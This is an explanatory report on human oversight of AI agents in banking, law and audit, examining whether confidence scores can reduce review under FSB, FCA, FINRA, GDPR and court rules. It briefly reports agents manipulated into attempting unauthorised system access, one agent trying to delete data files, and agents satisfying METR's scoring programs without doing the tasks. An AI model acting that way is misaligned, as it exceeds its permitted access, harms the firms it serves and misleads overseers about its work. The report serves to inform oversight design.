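# Human review of AI agents in finance, legal and audit work, and whether a model's stated uncertainty can reduce it

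## What human review of an AI agent means, and what a confidence score adds

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan several steps and carry them out with tools. Banks, law firms and auditors have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, but people remain responsible for the result. They exercise that responsibility through human review, in which someone checks what the agent has produced or is about to do, and accepts, changes or stops it. Reviewing everything becomes impractical as the volume grows. One proposal is for the agent to attach a confidence score to each piece of work, which is an estimate of the probability that the work is correct, so that people look closely only at work with low scores.

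A bank's accounts department might use an agent to match supplier invoices to payments. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the order number on an invoice, looks up the order, and pairs the invoice with a payment waiting in the accounts system. A clerk sees the pair on a screen and either approves it or sends it back. The bank pays the supplier only after the clerk approves.

Until the clerk reviews it, the agent's match between an invoice and a payment is only a proposal. If the match is wrong, the clerk discards it and the bank has lost half a minute. Without the clerk, the wrong supplier gets the money, or the right one gets it twice, and somebody has to ask for it back.

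The distinction is less clear in practice. A bookkeeping entry is an action too, but an accountant can usually reverse it, whereas money transferred to a fraudster's account may be impossible to recover. Agents also take actions while producing their answers. Suppose an invoice shows new bank details and the agent updates the supplier's record to complete the match. The clerk who approves the match sees a name and an amount and may never see the changed record. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Someone who reviews only the finished output would have no particular reason to notice such attempts.

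### The forms of oversight

The insurer's case comes from guidance by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates national financial authorities. The June 2026 consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists six common forms of human oversight, any of which could apply to the invoice agent.

| Form | What people do | With the invoice agent |
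|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each output or action before it takes effect | The clerk approves every match |
| Human-on-the-loop | The agent proceeds by itself, and a person steps in periodically or when a trigger fires | The agent releases payments; the clerk handles matches with low scores and checks a sample every Friday |
| AI-in-the-loop | People respond to alerts from an AI system that helps them monitor the work | A separate program looks for duplicate invoices and alerts the clerk |
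| Human-in-command | Managers decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its limits | The head of accounts decides which suppliers and what amounts the agent may handle |
| Kill switch | Someone halts the agent or restricts it in stages | The duty manager stops all payments, or sets the agent back to proposing matches |
| Contestability | People whom an output affects can appeal and obtain redress | A supplier whose invoice the agent rejected asks for a person to look again |

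A firm can run several of these at once, and the accounts department would want limits, a kill switch and a route for complaints whether or not the clerk reads every match. A confidence score might justify a narrower change, moving some of the matches from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. The FSB gives a low score as an example of when a person should step in. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB goes further on agents in its final text of 15 October 2026, asking firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

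The term "human-on-the-loop" covers checks made both before and after a payment goes out. If a low score holds a payment until the clerk has seen it, the clerk can still prevent the loss, whereas the Friday sample finds a wrong payment after the money has gone. A manager who hears that the bank has "a human on the loop" should ask whether the check happens before or after payment.

Having a person in the loop does not by itself guarantee meaningful oversight, which the FSB says requires people with sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A clerk with a few seconds per match and an hourly target has the authority but little ability or incentive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens review further, and the FSB suggests that firms investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. The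 fair comparison for any lighter scheme is therefore with the review that clerks actually perform, which may fall well short of the written procedure.

### Four purposes of review

The clerk's review catches errors, authorises a payment and attaches a name to the decision. Review also gives people outside the department a way to object, though usually later and to someone other than the clerk. A confidence score directly helps only with catching errors, because it estimates how likely the output is to be wrong. A clerk who can read only 100 of 1,000 matches can use the scores to choose the ones that appear most doubtful.

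Authorisation is about who may take an action. A payment of £400,000 may need a department head's signature even when everybody agrees that the invoice is genuine and the match correct, and a confidence score of 99.9% does not remove that requirement. For agents that handle transactions, the FSB draft mentions human approval or dual authorisation (consent from two people) above a certain value, and suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems.

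Approval limits exist partly to control errors, which is some reason to give a higher limit to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people do. But limits also prevent any single party from moving large sums alone, including a party whom an outsider has deceived. A forged invoice that copies a real order number and the exact amount may get a very high confidence score because every detail the agent can check matches, and the second signatory is there partly to guard against such cases.

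The FSB writes that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. If the bank stops reading every match, somebody must still answer for the ones nobody read, most plausibly the manager who chose the rule for what to read. That manager can use the scores as evidence that the rule was reasonable, but is still responsible.

Financial firms and their regulators disagree about who should be responsible for AI. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, which was their most common answer. Only 18% of firms gave that answer, while 35% preferred to decide case by case, which was the most common answer among firms. A bank that expects to share the blame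 with its software supplier may therefore find that its regulator holds the bank primarily responsible.

A supplier who objects to the agent's rejection of an invoice wants to speak to someone who can change the result. The supplier may know something the agent didn't, such as a revised price that the buyer agreed by telephone. A high confidence score does not resolve the objection. At most, a low score might have sent the invoice to the clerk before the rejection went out.

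### Reading a confidence score

A score of 90% on a match is a claim that the match has a nine in ten chance of being right. Whether the clerk should rely on that score depends on its calibration and its discrimination, which are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely confidence scores agree with actual results. If an agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the matches it scores at 90% are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank wrong outputs below correct ones. An agent can have either without the other. If 97% of all matches are correct and the agent scores every match at 97%, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help a clerk find the errors. If another agent scores every correct match at 60% and every wrong one at 50%, it is badly calibrated, but a clerk can find every error by reviewing the matches scored at 50%. Deciding which matches to review requires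 discrimination, and a manager who also wants to calculate the expected number of errors from the scores needs calibration too.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 matches in a day, and 30 of them are wrong. The department has set an escalation threshold of 95%, so any match with a confidence score below that goes to the clerk. Escalation means passing an output or action to a person instead of letting it proceed. That day, 120 matches fall below the threshold, including 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The other 880 are released items, meaning outputs that take effect without individual human review. Six of these are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs that score above the threshold, and their payments go out.

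A random sample of 120 matches would have contained three or four wrong ones on average. The 120 selected using the score contained 24, so the clerk can find many more errors for the same effort, but must still recognise them as wrong. Six bad payments, about 0.7% of the released items, still left the bank, and a clerk who read everything might have stopped some of them.

The responsible firm, here the bank, should decide in advance the highest error rate it will accept among released items. This is its tolerable error rate. If the bank had set it at 0.5%, the 0.7% rate would be too high, and the department would have to either raise the threshold, which gives the clerk more to read, or find a better confidence score.

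An error rate also counts a wrong £40 payment the same as a wrong £400,000 payment. This is one reason for mandatory approval, a rule that a person must approve a given kind of action whatever the confidence score. The accounts department might require it for all payments above a set amount and all changes to a supplier's bank details.

The department can learn most of these numbers without releasing any matches without review. It can do a parallel run, a trial that simulates the lighter review while full review continues. The clerk still reviews all 1,000 matches, and a colleague records which ones the threshold would have released and how many of those were wrong. The count leaves out any errors the clerk misses, because they are recorded as correct matches.

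### Why the question is pressing now

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cited this figure in June 2026, when the FSB published its draft. The figure counts pilots as adoption, with 29% of firms running pilots and 23% having gone on to wider use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the whole group as "already experimenting". The sample also leans towards young technology companies, with 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Among the traditional institutions the share was 45%, which is the better figure for banks. According to Fintech News Switzerland, the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the answers are becoming dated.

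Firms have started with work close to invoice matching. Process automation was the most common use of AI of any kind in the survey, with 79% of firms at least piloting it. Reviewers are already under strain in software engineering, where the Cambridge researchers conclude that the volume and speed of AI-written code make traditional manual review increasingly ineffective. Agents are also taking on longer jobs. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of deploying agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, The Asian Banker reported, though he added that longer-running ones are not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

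METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure how reliably agents complete tasks of different lengths. It times human experts on a set of tasks, then has agents attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR uses the results to fit a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent may be much faster.

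*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of the leading models at around 50 minutes. By February and March 2026, the 50% horizon of publicly available models had reached about 12 hours, according to figures from METR's Frontier Risk Report cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Their 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, so for the failure rate to fall from one in two to one in five, tasks have to be about an eighth as long. METR changed its task set between the 2025 and 2026 measurements, but found that the new estimates generally lay within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 5 to 61 hours for the 50% figure, but the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

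One failure in five would be far too many for payments. If a single curve of METR's type ran through both points, success would reach 95% only for tasks of about nine minutes or less, by a rough calculation. A person can match a single invoice in less time than that, but reconciling a month's accounts takes far longer. How far these figures apply to an accounts department is uncertain, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rests on software tasks. The curve may also overstate agents' success on long tasks. Metavert notes that, among runs counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% illegitimate, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

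A time horizon is an average. A manager can use it to guess what share of jobs of a given length will go wrong, but a clerk with 1,000 matches waiting needs to know which ones are wrong. For that, the bank would need a score that discriminates well between correct and incorrect matches on its own invoices.

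## Establishing what financial regulation requires

A bank that wants its invoice agent to release some matches without human review must first find out whether any rule requires a person to approve them. Few financial rules mention AI agents, so a compliance officer has to start from the action the agent takes. Different rules govern paying a supplier, refusing someone a loan and sending an order to a stock exchange, and most of them are older than language models.

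The officer lists every action the agent can take, including intermediate steps such as changing a supplier's bank details. For each action, she looks for a law that requires a person to be involved, then checks what the bank's supervisor has published about it, and then checks the bank's own approval limits. She works in this order because some sources are more binding than others. A bank that breaks a statute or a regulator's binding rule can face a fine or a claim for damages. Supervisory guidance describes how a supervisor expects banks to meet their obligations, and a bank may depart from it if it can justify the alternative. International recommendations are not binding unless a national authority adopts them.

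The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that published material on AI in UK financial services within 18 months, each with different legal tools. One is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. It has made no new rules for AI and applies its existing ones, including those that make senior managers personally accountable.

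### Binding rules on human involvement

The clearest legal requirement for human involvement applies to decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant must then have safeguards, which normally include the right to contest the decision and have a person review it.

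Article 22 does not cover paying a company's invoice, because the payment is not a decision about an individual. It does cover an agent that decides individuals' loan applications. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited a bank's ability to avoid the article by having an employee approve each of the agent's decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay, and a bank that received this score refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant would lose protection, because SCHUFA could say the decision was the bank's, and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had reached its score.

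Suppose a bank's loan officers accept 995 of the 1,000 refusals an agent proposes. That figure alone does not prove that the officers' involvement is nominal, because the agent may be right most of the time. But the bank would need to show that they examine the application, have the authority to overturn the refusal and do so when the facts call for it. If they spend ten seconds on each case, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that a court could treat the agent's output as the decision.

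If the bank lets the agent release loan decisions that have high confidence scores, nobody reviews the refusals among them, so they are clearly solely automated and the bank needs one of the three legal grounds. The bank could instead send every proposed refusal to an officer and let the agent release only approvals, but a loan that the borrower can't afford also does harm, and lending rules require an affordability check. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a lender has to check the text in force before relying on any of these grounds.

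The United Kingdom has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Lenders have more freedom to make such decisions than under the EU article, though the restrictions are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A UK lender could therefore issue an agent's refusal without human review in some cases where an EU lender could not, but both need staff who can reconsider the refusal afterwards.

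The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The bank that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers have deferred these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

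Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in credit scoring, but not that they approve each score. The drafters chose not to require individual approval for credit, since the same article requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on certain remote biometric identifications. A bank could meet the requirement for credit scoring with human-on-the-loop review, provided the reviewers have time to intervene.

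Brokers in the United States must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Rule 2210 generally requires a registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. If an AI agent writes an advertisement for ordinary investors, the principal still has to approve it, even if the agent's confidence score is high.

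FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, is more flexible. It requires a principal to review the firm's securities transactions, but allows a reasonably designed risk-based system in which the principal examines in detail only those most likely to involve violations. A confidence score could be one input to such a system, but it would be a poor sole input because an agent may be very sure that it carried out an instruction correctly even when the trade is unsuitable for the customer. The firm would need a score that estimates the chance of a violation.

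FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act without human validation and approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. Neither the report nor FINRA's January 2026 post on agents amends Rule 3110, so a broker has to design its supervision of agents under the existing rule.

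### What supervisors expect of banks

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, used to be the main guidance on models for American banks. It described how a bank should test a model before use, compare its predictions with actual results, and have someone independent and knowledgeable challenge it. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance therefore doesn't cover how a bank should validate its invoice agent or how often a clerk should check the agent's work.

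The exclusion leaves those choices to the bank, but its other obligations still apply. Federal safety-and-soundness standards call for internal controls suited to the bank's size and activities, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit. SR 26-2 is also not enforceable on its own, so an examiner who finds a badly supervised agent cannot simply cite a departure from the guidance and has to rely on the underlying law or on the danger to the bank.

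Banks could still benefit from using the older methods. If the accounts department wants to rely on confidence scores, someone outside the department should test whether low scores identify wrong matches, much as an independent validator would test a credit model. If the bank produces those scores with a conventional statistical model trained to predict which of the agent's matches are wrong, that model could fall within the SR 26-2 guidance even though the agent is outside it.

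The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, sets expectations for how they manage their models in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement has been in force since May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it can cover a system based on a language model. The PRA expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models, class them by risk, have them independently validated and use stronger controls, which can include human review, where a model has weaknesses. These expectations are not rules, and they leave the bank to decide which outputs a person should approve.

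The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples create no new requirements, but list clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the common features of firms that use AI responsibly. The examples also apply to AI built into other products, so a bank that buys accounting software with a built-in agent cannot leave the escalation triggers to the supplier.

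According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants meaningful oversight rather than box-ticking. The regulator found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and had no clear way to escalate problems when they emerged. For the accounts department, this means deciding who receives a low-scoring match, and what that person may do with it, before the agent starts releasing payments.

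Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will ask more of firms as AI systems become more autonomous and firms depend on them more. A firm whose agent only drafts proposals may reasonably decide that parts of the FCA's guidance matter less to it, but it would have to reconsider once the agent can pay suppliers.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations published in November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. However, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Under UK law, a senior manager can be personally liable for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A record of how well the scores worked, and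 of why the bank chose its escalation threshold, would help the manager show that they had taken such steps.

The FCA also plans to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and AI companies. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority bears most directly on approval, since it concerns what an agent may do on someone's behalf without asking again. Until the framework exists, firms have to work this out from general rules.

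### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

The FSB offers more detail than most national supervisors, though its recommendations carry the least legal force. Its June 2026 draft covers review in Sound Practice 10, one of twelve, which recommends that firms apply oversight "relevant to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity, and explainability" of each use of AI. Materiality means how much the use matters to the institution. An agent that sorts internal mail needs less supervision than one that pays suppliers, even if both make mistakes equally often.

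The FSB describes the practices in its draft as a menu and says it does not intend to set an international standard. Following them doesn't excuse a firm from local law. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors, because they bring together expectations that major regulators already have. A bank with offices in several countries may find it easier to build one review process around the FSB's list and add whatever each country requires.

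Under Sound Practice 10, having a person approve every decision in advance may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. The draft lists a low confidence score as a trigger for human-on-the-loop review. It also mentions confidence scores in a footnote on preventing automation bias, presumably because they can alert a reviewer to doubtful outputs. The passage on oversight sets no threshold for the score and no standard for its accuracy, so a bank could satisfy the wording with a score that barely separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. The FSB's separate practice on performance testing ought to expose that weakness.

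Other triggers in the draft don't depend on the score. Besides large transactions, it suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally set for the agent. If an invoice agent tried to change a supplier's bank details, the step would probably be both high-risk, because it could redirect every future payment, and out of scope, because the agent's job is to match invoices.

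People remain accountable even when software does most of the monitoring. To make this practical, the FSB suggests that firms document who is responsible at each stage and have staff who did not help build a system monitor it once it is in use. For the invoice agent, the team that chose the threshold would not also decide whether it is working.

The final text of 15 October 2026 kept this structure. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the publication, lists the same five factors for deciding how intensive oversight should be. The recommendations on agents became stronger, and besides the risk-based triggers for human approval, CNA reports new wording that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. A trigger based only on the confidence score would not fully meet this, because the score estimates how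 likely an error is, not how much damage it would do.

The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A head of accounts might raise a new clerk's £1,000 approval limit after a year of good work, but the same record is weaker evidence about an agent unless the bank checks the agent again whenever its tools or prompts change.

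### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

Financial regulators already allow trading programs to send orders without a person approving each one. These programs send orders far faster than a person could read them, so regulators require limits on the programs instead. Under the EU rules that have applied since 2018, a firm must block orders whose price, value or volume falls outside set bounds, and cap the number of messages a program can send. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff monitor trading in real time, and the firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

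Similarly, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders automatically before sending them. The case of Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows why a rule alone is not enough. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

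One encouraging lesson for agents is that regulators did not insist on individual approval once it became impossible, and people kept real control by setting limits, watching the results and deciding when to restart. An invoice agent could have similar limits on payment size, payments per hour and the total sent to any new account. These limits would also contain the damage from a repeated mistake, which a clerk reading one match at a time might not notice.

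The comparison fails in several ways, though. A simple program can check the few numbers in an order, but an agent's letter to a customer may be wrong in ways that no numerical limit will catch. A firm can see a trading loss in market prices within seconds and can often reverse its position at some cost. A wrongly refused loan may go unnoticed, because the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. A bad trade also puts the firm's own money at risk first, while a bad credit decision harms someone who had no part in choosing the system.

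Limits on trading programs, such as a maximum order value, apply whether or not the program has calculated that an order is correct. A confidence score often comes from the same agent that produced the output, so whatever caused an error about an invoice may also have raised the score. Algorithmic trading is therefore a good precedent for replacing human approval with external limits, but a much weaker one for replacing it with the agent's self-assessment.

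### The dispute over scale

A clerk who spends half a minute on each match can check about 1,000 in a working day, so 20,000 would need about twenty clerks. If the bank must hire people in proportion to the agent's output, it loses much of the reason for having an agent. Firms have raised the problem of scale at the Bank of England's roundtables on AI, and in responses to the FSB the industry asked for flexibility to match controls to risk. The GFMA (2026), a global association for capital-markets firms, argued for a principles-based and proportionate approach and against prescriptive use of the sound practices. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, broadly supported the draft as proportionate and focused on outcomes.

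Supervisors partly agree. The FSB draft says that using AI to help people monitor other AI may become warranted as firms adopt more AI. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026, on how AI could change retail finance by 2030, goes further. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's "autonomy spectrum", along which people move from performing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing agents' output.

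Supervisors resist oversight that exists only on paper. A firm short of clerks must still meet the FSB's test of meaningful oversight. Firms can reasonably reply that careful review of 100 doubtful matches is more meaningful than a glance at 1,000, and neither the FSB's nor the FCA's position contradicts that. The disagreement is mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. A firm that asks for proportionality is asking supervisors to trust its judgement of the risk, and supervisors want to see the evidence for that judgement.

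If a bank has staff approve every decision but lets the approvals become a formality, it pays for the clerks and gets little protection from them. Judging by the SCHUFA ruling, it may also lose the legal benefit of human involvement in consumer lending. Openly moving some decisions to human-on-the-loop review would at least force the bank to find a legal ground, set limits and provide a working route for complaints.

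### Whether a confidence score can replace an approval

None of the laws, guidance or recommendations above lets a high confidence score replace an approval that a rule requires. The FSB comes closest to endorsing scores, since it treats a low score as a reason to bring in a person. Scores can play a larger role where the bank set the approval requirement itself, or where a rule already lets the firm choose what to examine.

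| Action | Main source of the requirement | What a high confidence score can change |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a company's invoice | The bank's own payment limits and its duty to keep adequate controls | The bank may release the payment unread, within its limits |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | The bank's own controls; the FSB suggests approval for high-risk actions | Nothing, if the bank has made approval mandatory |
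| Refusing a consumer loan in the EU | GDPR Article 22 | The bank may release the refusal only if a legal ground applies and the safeguards are in place |
| Refusing a consumer loan in the UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The bank has more freedom to release it, but still needs the safeguards |
| Publishing an advertisement to US retail investors | FINRA Rule 2210 | Nothing, where the rule requires a principal's approval |
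| Reviewing a US broker's transactions | FINRA Rule 3110 | The score may help to select which ones a principal examines in detail |

The compliance officer in the accounts department has fairly wide discretion over ordinary invoices. She can propose changing the bank's policy so that the clerk no longer approves matches that score above the threshold when the invoice is below a set value. Whoever has authority over that policy must approve the change, and the bank should record it as a policy change. If the clerk stopped reading high-scoring matches while the written procedure still required approval, the bank would be breaching its own controls, however accurate the scores were.

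## Establishing what legal practice requires

A supplier whose invoice the bank's agent has wrongly rejected may go to a law firm to get its money. The firm could have its own agent, which searches the supplier's emails, reads the contract, drafts advice on whether to sue and prepares the claim for court. The partner in charge would like to stop reading some of this work, but his duties fall largely on him personally, whereas most of those the bank's compliance officer looked up fall on the bank. If the work is wrong, a judge or a professional regulator can fine him, reprimand him or stop him from practising.

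Some of these duties come from rules of professional conduct and others from a lawyer's obligations to the court. The partner has to separate the two because he has some choice about how closely to check under the conduct rules, but very little when the duty is to the court.

### Conduct rules and the lawyer's signature

Each US state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers, most of them based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1, on competence, requires the skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers who help with the work act in line with the lawyer's own duties. In 2012 the ABA changed that rule's title from non-lawyer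 "assistants" to non-lawyer "assistance", which is broad enough to cover outside suppliers and, on a common reading, software.

A partner can satisfy Rule 5.3 without reading every page. If a paralegal has sent payment reminders for years without trouble, looking at a few each month is probably a reasonable effort.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing in federal court. By presenting it to the court, he certifies that, to the best of his knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A lawyer who files an invented case in good faith has not knowingly lied, so he may not have broken the candour rule, but he has probably failed to make a reasonable inquiry.

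The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the signer cannot delegate this responsibility, even to a trusted partner. Since 1993 the signer's firm has normally shared the penalty, but the signer's duty remains. Some federal judges also require lawyers to disclose any use of AI or to certify that a person has checked the result.

A lawyer whose inquiry must be "reasonable under the circumstances" would struggle to justify relying on a citation because an agent scored it at 99%. What counts as reasonable depends on what else he could have done, and he could have looked the case up in a few minutes. California's Court of Appeal left little room for such a defense in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), where nearly all the quotations from cases in a lawyer's opening brief were false. Applying state rules, the court fined the lawyer $10,000 and declared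 that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

### How much verification the ABA expects

Outside court filings, the best argument for lighter review comes from Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the Model Rules that most states have adopted in some form. State ethics committees have since issued their own opinions applying existing conduct rules to AI, including in Texas and Oregon in February 2025.

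The committee considers that the degree of independent verification a competent lawyer needs depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If he has tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts himself, and found the summaries accurate, he does not necessarily have to read all the rest. The committee adds that a tool built for legal work, or one doing a limited job such as suggesting ideas, may need less verification, particularly if the lawyer's experience gives him a reasonable basis for relying on it.

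The committee also says a lawyer may not rely solely on AI for work that calls for professional judgement. Before submitting anything to a court, the lawyer must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct errors such as misstatements of law or a failure to mention a controlling case. This part of the opinion makes no exception for tools that have performed well in the past.

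The contract example comes close to permitting the partner to do a parallel run followed by sampling, but it doesn't specify how many contracts to test or how accurate the summaries must be. It also concerns a tool's reliability on a type of work, whereas a confidence score applies to a single output. If the firm's tests show that summaries scored above 95% are almost always right and those scored lower are often wrong, reading only the lower-scored summaries would modestly extend the committee's reasoning. That is an inference, however, and a lawyer who relied on it would want to keep the test results.

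A commentary in National Law Review objects to the weight the opinion gives to experience, because suppliers keep changing their tools. It finds the opinion inconsistent, since the committee itself describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target". The criticism is fair when a lawyer relies on a general impression that the tool has always worked, but it applies less to a firm that retests the tool after each update on a fixed set of contracts with known answers.

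Opinion 512 is harder to apply to agents because its examples concern text that a lawyer can check before using. If the firm's agent emails the bank's lawyers to propose a settlement, the offer may bind the supplier before anyone at the firm has seen it. The partner would have to decide which actions the agent may take, as well as how closely to read its drafts.

### False citations in the English courts

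English judges have taken a similar position on court documents. In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a very junior barrister's written argument against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), an earlier judge could not establish that AI had invented them, but he ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators. He sharply criticised the solicitors for calling the citations "minor citation errors".

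The second case was a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 authorities in the claimant's documents, 18 did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it, whereas clients usually rely on their lawyer's research. The solicitor was still responsible because solicitors have a duty to check the authorities.

The High Court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. The sanctions it set out for submitting false material include costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator (New Law Journal, 2025). Heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and in future cases the court will ask whether they have. A managing partner therefore has a duty to organise the checking,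 in addition to each lawyer's own duty to check.

A year later, *Cork v Smith* showed how review could fail in a firm with several levels of it. A junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, researched a point of insolvency law using an AI tool that the firm had been piloting. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) recounts that the AI produced false text presented as part of an insolvency rule, and that misleading statements reached the court in two letters. New Law Journal's *AI wake-up call for law firms* reports that senior lawyers had signed off the letters without knowing that anyone had used AI. In May 2026 the High Court publicly admonished the firm, a senior associate and a partner, according to TAG Alliances' *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*.

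Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* notes that the tool had warned the junior solicitor to check the primary sources. The warning was in a 59-page chat transcript, and the people who approved the letters saw only the letters. A confidence score could fail to reach them in the same way. If the firm wants a low score to trigger closer review, the person who signs the draft has to see the score with it. The score would also need to distinguish well between drafts that are likely to contain errors and those that are not, which a general warning to check the sources does not do.

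### Delegating to people and to software

Solicitors have always delegated work, and the partner's best argument for sampling under English law comes from a recent dispute over how closely they must supervise it. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may conduct litigation, which includes formal steps such as issuing a claim. In September 2025 a High Court judge ruled in the *Mazur* case that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor in this work but could not do it, even under supervision. Many firms had relied on such employees for decades.

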